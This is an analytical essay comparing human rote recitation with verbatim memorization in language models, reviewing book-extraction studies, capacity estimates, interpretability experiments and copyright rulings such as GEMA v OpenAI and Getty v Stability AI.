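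That suggestion is weak evidence that reciters replay a stored sequence. Scans of brain structure do not show what a person does while reciting, and there could be many reasons why one region did not differ. The study compared the groups at a single time and reported no memory test. The differences it found did not track how much the men had practiced after their training, which Hartzell and colleagues attributed partly to the small sample. *Focal cortical thickness correlates of exceptional memory training in Vedic priests* (Kalamangalam and Ellmore, 2014), an earlier and smaller study of eleven priests in Houston, found only two areas of thicker cortex. The men Hartzell and colleagues scanned are also a poor test of recall without meaning, because they all rated themselves fluent in Sanskrit.

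### Whether long verbatim recall needs writing

JB learned from a printed book, and anyone memorizing the Qur'an today can consult one. According to Carr's summary in *Torah on the Heart* (2010), the psychologist Ian Hunter argued in the 1980s that people cannot memorize more than about fifty words exactly without writing or some other memory aid. Carr adds that anthropologists have found nearly exact recall of some ritual and musical texts, but that these cases are isolated and the texts fairly short.

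*Memory in Oral Tradition* (Goody, Fara and Patterson, 1998) also treats verbatim memory as more typical of societies with writing. Jack Goody, an anthropologist, recorded performances of the Bagre, a long myth of the LoDagaa people of northern Ghana. The versions varied from one recital to the next, partly because nobody there required the same words each time. Goody also knew people who could not give a connected account of a funeral or an initiation, but once the ceremony began, each act led to the next and people helped one another remember. Such cues can preserve the order of events even when the wording changes.

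Without a record, even the reciter cannot be sure that a recital is exact, as Lord's Yugoslav singers show. A written copy lets someone catch a mistake before it becomes part of the text. Carr describes a Greek vase painting that seems to show this kind of checking, with a youth reciting to a teacher who holds the text.

Ancient manuscripts also contain signs that scribes relied on memory. Scribes who copy by eye tend to skip lines or misread letters, and the result often makes no sense. But early manuscripts of Homer, and many from Egypt and Mesopotamia, differ in ways that make sense in both versions, such as synonyms, changed word order, and small words added or left out. Carr attributes these differences to scribes who wrote partly from memory. Yet the manuscripts of Homer agree so closely over thousands of lines that he thinks people must have used written texts to help them memorize.

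The Vedas are the main objection to the claim that people need writing to pass on long texts word for word. Goody held that people could not have transmitted the Vedas without writing, but Schiffman, a linguist, agrees with Staal that the Indian evidence contradicts this. The scripts of historical India probably arrived not long before the third century BC, perhaps a thousand years after brahmins had fixed the text of the Rigveda. *Dates of written Rgveda*, a message forwarded to a mailing list for scholars of India, adds that the Vedas remained unwritten even after people began writing other things. The surviving manuscripts of the Rigveda are no older than the eighth century AD.

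Staal's best argument that the words are that old is linguistic. Nineteenth-century philologists compared ancient languages from Europe to India to work out what an early relative of Sanskrit should look like, and the Rigveda matched. The brahmins who recited it knew nothing of this research, so they could not have made the text fit. Carr replies that no documents survive from the purely oral period. The match is good evidence that generations of reciters did not modernize the words as an epic singer would, but it cannot show that they lost none, since there is no early copy to compare.

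Hunter's claim, at least as Carr summarizes it, is consistent with the Vedic case because it allows for aids other than writing, and reciting in overlapping pairs is one. The stronger claim, that only writing works, looks wrong. Learning a long text seems to require some way of catching errors that doesn't depend on the reciter's own sense of what sounds right. That can be a book, a teacher who already knows the text, or a second version with the words in a different order. JB kept a copy of *Paradise Lost* nearby when he performed and looked at it when he couldn't remember the words.

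### Rote recall as a chain of phrases

Rubin's early account of recall was much simpler than his later theory, which emphasizes constraints. In *Very long-term memory for prose and verse* (1977), he asked people for well-known passages they had learned long before. He reported that they recalled only parts, but recalled those parts exactly, and he found no evidence of reconstruction. The recall was not quite exact, since Brewer and Hay found "our forefathers" for Lincoln's "our fathers" in the same study's data. Rubin concluded that people store pieces of the wording and that each piece leads to the next. Recall tended to start and stop where a speaker would take a breath, so the pieces are probably phrases rather than single words.

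Rote recall in people is probably a chain of this kind, which they build by repetition and have to keep repeating to maintain. Hafiz who memorize the Qur'an without knowing Arabic are the best evidence that this can work without understanding the meaning. But the Qur'an as they learn it has rhythm and melody, so they don't show that it can work without any structure. Rubin found that people recalled more of a passage when they heard the music, and also when they were given a word's first letter.

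People even add structure to material that has none. Black and colleagues mention a learner who practiced until he could repeat about 80 digits after hearing them once. He was interested in running, and he remembered the digits by grouping them into running times.

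## The case that models store the texts they recite

Supporters of the storage view argue that if a model produces a long passage from a short prompt, the passage must have been in its weights, because the text could continue in far too many ways for anyone to guess the right one. Similarly, people who recite the Qur'an without knowing Arabic must have stored its words, since they cannot work them out from the meaning.

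A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage by guessing. If the author of a passage had only two equally good options for each token, 50 tokens could be written in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about a quadrillion. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested guessing by giving Llama 3.1 70B prefixes from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel that came out after the model's training data ended, and computing the probability of the next 50 tokens. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, only one of about 62,000 passages reached a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, even with prefixes of 200 tokens or more. Their threshold for extraction, one in a thousand, is ten trillion times higher.

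The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, quoted by Cooper and colleagues, says that when a model outputs a long and unique piece of training data, "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored it somewhere. Cooper and colleagues also cite an earlier article in which Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that the text must be in the parameters because a model is "not a magical portal" to some other source.

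OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" (quoted in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026), and Google told the same office that a model contains no copy of its training data. The blog post *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, which sides with authors, calls such claims simply false. They are defensible only if "copy" means something like a file on a disk, because book extraction shows that the wording of some books is in the weights.

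### How much of a book comes out

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They picked half at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of Llama. For each book, they took a 100-token window starting at every tenth character, used the first 50 tokens as the prefix, and computed the probability that the model would produce the other 50, the suffix. They then calculated the share of the book's text that lay in at least one suffix whose probability passed their threshold.

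For Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, the share was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and practically everything for George Orwell's *1984*. Stricter thresholds show how firmly a model holds a book. The table gives the share of two books that Cooper and colleagues could extract when they required each suffix to have a probability of at least 1%, 10% or 50%:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
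|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Even Llama 3.1 70B reproduced less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books, although it reproduced more than 10% of many others. Across random passages from Books3, Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6%. A company that cites the average and an author who cites *Harry Potter* can both be describing the same model accurately.

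Size explains only part of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, models of about the same size from other developers, yielded 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models usually yielded more than older ones of similar size.

How much text can be extracted also depends on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so some of the low figures understate what the model holds. But one stretch of about 45,000 characters in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* remained largely unextractable however long the prefix was.

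These experiments used open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model only a short piece of a book's opening and measured how much of the book it reproduced nearly word for word, ignoring matching blocks shorter than 100 words. In the best run for each model, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of three other books, two of them out of copyright.

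Here too the results were uneven, and most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They are also lower limits on what the weights hold, because commercial products block some output. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that further training can make a released model recite long passages of books that it did not recite before. All the commercial models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

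Researchers who know a model's entire training data can sample from all of it. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, did this for 20 open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training sequence and checked whether it recited the next 32. Larger models recited more than smaller ones in the same family, and rates differed by up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, a family trained only on code, recited nearly 10% of the sampled sequences, and the first generation of OLMo recited the least.

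About three quarters of the text the Pythia models recited was code or other text with a rigid format. Free-flowing prose made up 5.5% of the sequences recited by the model with 1 billion parameters and 8.6% of those recited by the model with 12 billion. A high rate of recall may therefore be weak evidence that a model has stored books.

### Strings that nobody could guess

Even a distinctive novel has grammar, plot and style, so a model could conceivably rebuild some of it. A string of random letters has none of these, so a model that learns to recite one must have memorized it.

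In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on the same random strings. In the main experiments, each string had 1,024 tokens, drawn from an alphabet of 2 to 26 letters. After each pass, they checked how often the model's most probable next token was correct, given the correct tokens before it.

Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B, a small Microsoft model, spent about the first eight passes learning which letters occur in the string. Their accuracy was then still no better than random guessing, which is one in 26 for the full alphabet. After that, they began to learn the position of each letter. With alphabets of 13 or 26 letters, they predicted every token correctly within 100 passes, so greedy decoding will reproduce the string. They are very unlikely to have matched it by chance, since the full alphabet allows about 10¹⁴⁴⁹ strings of 1,024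 letters.

Surprisingly, the models took longer to learn strings of only two or four different letters, even though these strings contain less information. Llama2-13B learned them after all the others, and the two smaller models had not finished learning them after 100 passes. Alphabet size was not the cause, because strings of 26 letters also became harder to learn when Speicher and colleagues made one letter much more common than the others. They do not offer a firm explanation.

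The models also learned the tokens of a string in no particular order. A model might learn the 900th letter before the 10th, whereas John Basinger learned *Paradise Lost* in order, a few lines at a time. Training on a text adjusts the predictions at all its positions together, so there is no reason to expect a model to learn the beginning first.

A hundred passes is not a threshold for ordinary training, because Speicher and colleagues usually trained on one string by itself, whereas the copies of a real text are scattered among billions of other texts. When they trained a model on several random strings one after another, it forgot the earlier ones, though it forgot less as it trained on more of them. They still saw the same two phases when they embedded the strings in Wikipedia text.

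These experiments show that a model can learn by rote when it has no alternative, but it does have one with English text, so they don't show that it learns Lincoln's speech this way. In one experiment in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), the researchers attached random token sequences to 100 children's stories and repeated them 128 times during training. They warn that such sequences may not be very representative of the documents that models actually memorize, and in another experiment they repeated ordinary stories instead.

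### How many bits a model can hold

A model can store a book only if it has enough capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training models on data whose information content they knew exactly.

One experiment used sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No token helps to predict any other, so general knowledge is useless and the model can improve only by memorizing.

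After training a model on *N* sequences, they calculated how many bits it would take to write the sequences down with the help of the model's predictions. A token to which the model gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is 11 bits if the model has learned nothing, 1 bit if it gives the right token a probability of one half, and almost none if it is nearly certain. The saving is what the model has memorized:

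memorized bits = 704 × *N* − bits needed with the model's help

When *N* was small, the models memorized everything. As Morris and colleagues increased *N*, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the sequences. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, and models of different shapes were usually close to 3.6. Each parameter was a 16-bit number, so most of its bits were not available for storage. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

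At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 252 billion bits. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens, and a good language model not trained on it needs an average of 3 bits per token to encode it, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of one in eight. The novel then takes 300,000 bits, so the 70-billion-parameter model could hold 840,000 such novels. By this estimate, it could hold every book in Books3 several times over if it held nothing else.

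But books are a small part of what a model trains on. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, those tokens come to 45 trillion bits, about 180 times what the 70-billion-parameter model could hold. Duplicates would reduce the figure, since a model needs to store a repeated text only once. The model also needs capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned. It can therefore contain only a small fraction of its training data, but that does not make it less likely to contain *Harry Potter*, which would take up about a millionth of its capacity.

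The 3.6 figure comes from models with no more than 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 70 billion parameters is a large extrapolation. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on how many invented facts a model can learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' general approach with random labels and a different set of small models, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, but the true capacity may be higher because training was short.

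All of these numbers depend on the data and the length of training, so 3.6 bits per parameter does not hold for every language model. The differences hardly matter for the storage view, because even at 0.78 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would have room for about 180,000 novels.

### Whether courts see a copy in the weights

Even if a model's weights contain the wording of a song or book, a court may have to decide whether that makes the model a copy. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts, the Munich Regional Court decided that it does. GEMA is a German organization that collects royalties for musicians. Ahmed and colleagues summarize the ruling as finding that both the lyrics in the output and the memorized lyrics in the model can be infringing copies. The case went to appeal.

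The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Copyright law is territorial, so an English court cannot punish copying during training abroad, but it can act if the model people use in Britain is itself an infringing copy. The judge found that the model was not, because "Stable Diffusion does not itself store the data on which it was trained".

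Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, one of whom is a law professor, think the court might well have decided differently if Getty had proved that the weights retained copies. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report in a journalists' union newsletter, lists four infringements that the court found. Suno had copied the songs in the United States to train its model, the model reproduced them in Germany by memorizing them, Suno offered that model to the public, and the model's outputs reproduced the songs again.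 Suno has to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) in the German newspaper *taz*.

The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some detail to save space, and a program rebuilds the picture or sound from what is left, but an MP3 of a song is still considered a copy of it. The Freelance says the decision directly contradicts the Getty ruling. Some of the disagreement may be about facts, since one case concerned an image generator and the other a music generator, and one may have memorized more than the other, but the rest is about what counts as storing.

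The comparison with MP3 files is a good answer to the claim that weights are only numbers, because an MP3 is only numbers too. But the numbers in an MP3 file belong to one song, so anyone can delete the file without affecting the rest of a music collection. Nobody has a general way to remove a song from a model without affecting the rest of the model.

American courts have not yet had to decide the question on strong evidence. In 2025 two courts held, in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues report that both judges noted how little evidence the authors had offered that the models could reproduce their books. Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in the second case, wrote *Sandman Slim*, and none of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested yielded even half a percent of it. J. K. Rowling would have had much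 stronger evidence in a suit over Llama.

The legal stakes are highest for models that anyone can download. Cooper and colleagues point out that American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work and lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. A company may also be liable for a model's output alone. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google might be liable for copyright infringement in the responses of its chatbot, Gemini.

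### Replies to the storage view

Morris and colleagues argue that a model's output doesn't prove it memorized the text. The right prompt can make a language model produce almost any string, and a model that can add will complete a sum it has never seen. This is a fair criticism of careless tests, but it does little to weaken the book studies. A six-token prompt is too short to supply the text of a novel, and tests on unseen books show that models rarely guess a 50-token passage correctly.

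A more serious reply is that models recite mainly what the training data repeats. Morris and colleagues also trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the models recited less of it, until they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. At that point, memory of particular passages was not needed to explain the completions. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, but the result suggests that a small model trained on plenty of data does not store text it has seen once well enough to recite it.

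The books that models recite are the ones people quote and copy most. Among 81 books, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it they could recover. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, added passages from old books to its training data, then tested whether the model could recite 10,672 of them. Its output closely matched the original for only 22, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which appear repeatedly elsewhere in the data.

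Some models recite famous passages from books they probably never trained on in full. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. All four were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Inexact copies also help models recite a text, as Liu and colleagues found in 2025 when they retrained models without the texts the models had recited.

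Frequency only partly explains which sequences models recite. Chen and colleagues found that recited sequences tend to contain more frequent material than others, but that models also recited some rare sequences and failed to recite some frequent ones.

All of this is compatible with models storing texts, and it shows which texts they store. Basinger had to go over *Paradise Lost* many times, and it would be odd to say that he had therefore not memorized it. The evidence does rule out the broad claim that a model is a compressed copy of all its training data. The storage view is well supported for a limited number of often-repeated texts, but poorly supported for the average page of that data.

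The other main reply is that a text can be encoded in the weights without being localized there. The number of bits measures how much a model has retained about a novel, but not how that information is arranged in the weights. One model might keep its 300,000 bits in a block of weights that does nothing else, while another might spread them over weights that also help it write about cooking and tax law. Both would recite the novel equally well and have the same capacity on Morris and colleagues' test.

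The estimate of 3 bits per token also depends on a great deal of general knowledge. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits without any knowledge of language. If a model needs only 3 bits, the other 14 come from grammar, meaning and everything else it has learned from other texts.

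## The case that models reconstruct the texts they recite

Supporters of the reconstruction view think a model only has to learn the words in a passage that it can't already predict, much as the ballad singers Rubin studied only have to remember what story, rhythm and rhyme don't determine.

Huang and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in 2024. They propose that a model rebuilds a passage token by token, using its general knowledge of language, and that it has no weights or mechanisms dedicated to reciting. Their evidence comes from Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

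### Two copies of one model

Training a control model from scratch is expensive, so Huang and colleagues started from a checkpoint, a copy of Pythia saved partway through its training. They continued training two copies of this checkpoint on the same data in the same order, except that they replaced some of one copy's training examples with new passages at regular intervals. That copy was the treatment model, and the other was the control.

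Huang and colleagues used 100 passages of 256 tokens each, all published after 2020, when Pythia's training data ends. The passages came from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels, and code in three new programming languages. Searches confirmed that none overlapped with the training data by more than 50 characters. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage to make a version with the same vocabulary but almost no structure.

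In the main experiments, each passage appeared once in every 10,000 or 50,000 training examples. To measure recall, the researchers prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the passage, except some repetitive ones. They recorded the longest run of correct tokens that greedy decoding produced after any of these prompts. This measure is generous because it takes the best of hundreds of attempts, so even a passage the model had never seen would probably score a few tokens.

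### What makes a passage easier to recall

The models recalled very little of a passage they had seen only once. Huang and colleagues put a passage into a single batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and tested the model every 10 steps for the next 200. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled an average of 12 tokens at its best, or 5 when the passages were shuffled. These conditions favored recall because the adjustments were about twice as large as normal for that stage, and because Pythia's real batches have 1,024 examples, which dilutes the effect of each one.

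Pythia recites some sequences that seem to occur only once or twice in its training data. Huang and colleagues examined such cases and found that 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Another 21% were variants of more common text, 17% continued a pattern such as a numbered list, and 8% combined familiar phrases.

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, the researchers' summary of their own work, gives an example from a list of medical abbreviations. Given a prompt ending with "SGOT", the model correctly continues with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the next entry in the list. This text occurs once in the training data, but an earlier checkpoint, saved before training reached the text, could already produce it. Similarly, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a small OLMo-2 model still completed over 60% of a set of sequences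 after retraining without any exact copies of them.

By contrast, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, another open model, retained many complex sequences after a single exposure. Some of these sequences seemed to disappear, then came back later in training without another exposure.

But Duan and colleagues counted another text as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with the part of the sequence they tested. One of their examples is a blog disclaimer advising readers to verify product claims with the manufacturer. The stock wording in the tested part is only about 26 tokens long, so the same disclaimer on other blogs might not count as a repeat. After the stock wording, the model failed to produce the sentence about this particular blog. Its recall looks more like one of Huang and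 colleagues' templates than like memory of a single document.

Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data of models starting from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps, and the models from later checkpoints recalled longer stretches. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also recalled more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

Later checkpoints recalled longer stretches of ordinary passages. The reconstruction view predicts this, because a better model finds an ordinary passage less surprising and has less to learn from it. But later checkpoints also recalled longer stretches of the shuffled passages, where knowledge of English hardly helps. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on web addresses and ID numbers may teach models an efficient way to store arbitrary strings. If so, part of the improvement comes from better rote learning.

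The models generally recalled ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. At the lower insertion rate, the only exception was the 2.8-billion-parameter model at 10,000 steps. The gap narrowed when the passages appeared more often, especially for the smaller model. Structure seems to reduce the number of repetitions a model needs to learn a passage, but a model can also learn shuffled text if it is repeated enough.

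In a sample of about 2,000 recited tokens, the control model predicted about 25%. Some of the tokens came from shuffled passages, so the share for ordinary prose alone is probably higher.

### Replacing one internal state at a time

If the opening of a passage calls up the whole passage from memory, every recited token should depend on the opening. Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which Stanford AI Lab illustrates with the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. Given the text from "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" to "perfectly normal", the model continues with "thank you very much".

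As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a state for each token, a list of numbers that later layers use. The researchers run the model on a random text and record its state at one layer and one position, for example at layer 9 and the position of "Dursley" in the *Harry Potter* prompt. Then they run the model on the *Harry Potter* prompt, but replace its state at that layer and position with the recorded one. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, and the model computes its next token from the altered state.

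If the model no longer produces "thank", it needed the information that the researchers overwrote. If it still produces "thank", it either did not need that information or could get it from somewhere else. The researchers repeat this with many random texts, for every layer and every token of the prompt. To test each later token, they leave the words recited so far in place and again overwrite states in the prompt. They count a recited token as dependent on the prompt if overwriting the state in at least one place usually changes the prediction.

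In the example, "thank" depended on the name "Dursley", but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". Huang and colleagues found that across 50 inserted passages, too, fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the recital went on. Many later tokens depended on words already recited, in ways that resemble grammar. For instance, an object depended on its verb, and a closing parenthesis on the opening one. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed similar patterns on 50 sequences it had memorized during its original training.

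Huang and colleagues conclude that no state in the prompt encodes the entire passage. They suggest that the model may have memorized only some of the tokens and may fill in the rest by ordinary prediction.

The experiment is good evidence that the opening does not retrieve a passage as a single block. But it does not rule out a chain in which every few words cue the next few, as in Rubin's early account of rote recall. If a model had learned by rote that "much" follows "thank you very", then "much" would depend on those words and not on "Dursley", which is what the test found. To distinguish a chain from reconstruction, one could check whether the control model also predicts most of the tokens that don't depend on the prompt. Huang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

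The method may also miss some dependence on the prompt, because it overwrites only one state at a time. Suppose either "Dursley" or "Privet Drive" is enough to identify the book. Overwriting either one alone would then change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them.

### Whether the trigger is a meaning or a wording

Most of the dependencies that Huang and colleagues found were on middle-layer states. They take this to mean that recitation depends more on abstract features, such as a name belonging to a *Harry Potter* character, than on the exact tokens.

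Evidence for reconstruction comes from tests that change words in the prompt. A 6.9-billion-parameter model still produced the original continuation of a Harry Potter passage when the prompt placed the Dursleys on Oak Street, or when it called the family Slytherin and placed them at number 21. It did not when the prompt called the family Kingsley, a name less closely tied to the books. Across the tests, replacing a word with a related one was more likely to preserve the recitation than replacing it with a random one.

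Not all the examples fit this explanation, however. The model continued correctly from "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive", but when the prompt kept the original "of number four, Privet Drive", it wrote that the Weasleys were expecting their first child. Changing "proud to say" to "glad to say" also stopped the recital, although the meaning is nearly the same and the family was still called Dursley. Meaning helps trigger the recital, but the exact wording evidently matters too.

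Models can also learn a text from copies that differ slightly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted ten copies of each of 100 sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They measured how well the model's predictions distinguished the inserted sequences from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each sequence was about 100 tokens long:

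| Copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens changed in all but one | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens changed in all but one | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), later work by this group found that copies with 10% of their content changed still have 60–80% of the effect of exact ones. A model can therefore assemble its memory of a text from overlapping pieces. But the pieces could themselves be stored word for word, so this does not show that the memory is abstract.

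### Moving states from one model to the other

In their most original experiment, Huang and colleagues transferred internal states from the treatment model to the control model. They used the 160-million-parameter models and left out the tokens that the control model could already predict.

Both models read a prompt that makes the treatment model recite. The researchers copy the treatment model's states at one layer into the control model, let the control model finish the computation, and check whether it produces the recited token. The control model did so 85% of the time when the states came from the last layer. The two models' states are therefore mostly interchangeable, as expected of two copies that diverged only recently.

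The researchers then asked which model's weights had to do the work at each layer. For an MLP layer, they compared three versions of the transfer:

- **Neither input nor output:** They copy the states that bypass the MLP layer, but the control model's MLP layer still works from its own input.
- **Input:** They also copy the input to the MLP layer, so the control model's weights process the treatment model's state.
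- **Output:** They copy the result that the treatment model's own MLP layer computed.

Suppose the baseline version produces the recited token in 20% of cases, the version with only the layer's input copied in 44%, and the version with its output copied in 60% (the numbers are invented). Copying the input then adds 24 percentage points and copying the output adds 40, so the control model's weights at that layer can reproduce 24/40, or 60%, of the effect of the treatment model's weights. The researchers calculated this share for the attention layers in the same way.

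The share was above 50% for most layers, even though the control model had never seen the passages. In these layers, most of the computation that leads to the next recited token was learned from other text. The share was only about 30% for four of the early layers, two MLP and two attention. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store some of the memorized information.

This kind of transfer could make the control model produce one or two recited tokens, but almost never four. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the memorized information is spread across tokens. A rote chain would give the same result, because the control model has not learned the later links.

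A related experiment trained only the MLP layers and froze the rest of the model, including the attention layers. When each passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, this model recited 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a model with all its weights trained. When each passage appeared once in every 50,000, it could not recite them. Attention learned from other text is thus largely sufficient for reciting a passage that appears often enough, but the MLP layers have to change.

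### Testing the argument

The argument for reconstruction can be set out in four steps:

1. If particular weights held a passage, they would do work that the control model's weights could not do, and the opening would control the whole recital.
2. The control model predicts a quarter of the recited tokens without help. For the others, most of its layers can do more than half of the work once they receive the right input.
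3. Many recited tokens depend on recent words and not on the opening.
4. Therefore no particular weights hold the passage, and the model rebuilds it with the machinery it uses for all text.

The experiments support the claims about what the two models do, but the conclusion goes too far. The control model has the same general machinery but cannot recite the passages, so the treatment model must have stored something specific to them. The control model failed to predict three quarters of the recited tokens, which roughly indicates how much the treatment model stored.

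The transfer experiment does not show otherwise, because the researchers took the input from a model that had trained on the passages, and that input carried some of the specific information. The two models are also nearly identical, since they share 80,000 steps of training and differ only in what they learned over the equivalent of another one or two thousand. If the treatment model had stored a passage through small changes in every layer, each layer of the control model could still do most of the computation needed to recite it.

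The shuffled passages are a more direct problem for this view. Like Speicher and colleagues' random strings, they have almost no structure to help a model reconstruct them, yet the models recalled parts of them. Models may also learn by rote the words in ordinary prose that they can't predict. The differences in the early layers also count against a strict version of the view, because they suggest that the memorized information is more concentrated in some places than in others, even if nobody can separate it cleanly.

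At one point Huang and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion, which their experiments support well: reciting is "in part simply language model decoding as usual". They also predict that it will be very difficult to remove memorized text without making the model worse, and later research has tested that prediction on other models.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used a similar design with larger models, which they trained from scratch. Their main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and come in pairs. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times.

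The results match Huang and colleagues' finding that repetition and model size are important for memorization. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter models. The same number of copies had less effect when the training data was five times as large.

Wei and colleagues also found that models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and recalled texts best when all the copies came in the last quarter. This could be because better models memorize more easily, or because a model has less time to forget what it sees last. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence on the first explanation, because they tested each checkpoint after the same number of exposures.

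Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular old books better than passages from obscure ones, because other documents are more likely to discuss the popular books. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models. Knowing about a book evidently does little to help a model reproduce its wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn facts and styles from documents without memorizing any of the documents word for word.

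Training on exact copies also seems to tie a model's memory to their wording. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on many paraphrases of each biography. At high numbers of repetitions, it was better at supplying personal details when prompted with only a name than it was after training on exact copies. If reciting depended mainly on abstract meaning, exact copies should have worked about as well.

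Leaving some of a passage's words out of what a model learns to predict can test whether general knowledge fills the gaps in a memorized passage. *Apertus* used a method of this kind, called Goldfish Loss, to prevent recitation. It reports that its models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, reproduced book passages inserted into the training data no better than the baseline, regardless of how often the passages appeared or how long the prefix was.

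If general knowledge could reliably supply the missing words, the models should have recited at least parts of these passages. The result is not conclusive, because one wrong word can throw off the rest of a recitation, and training on so much other data may have weakened the models' memory of the passages.

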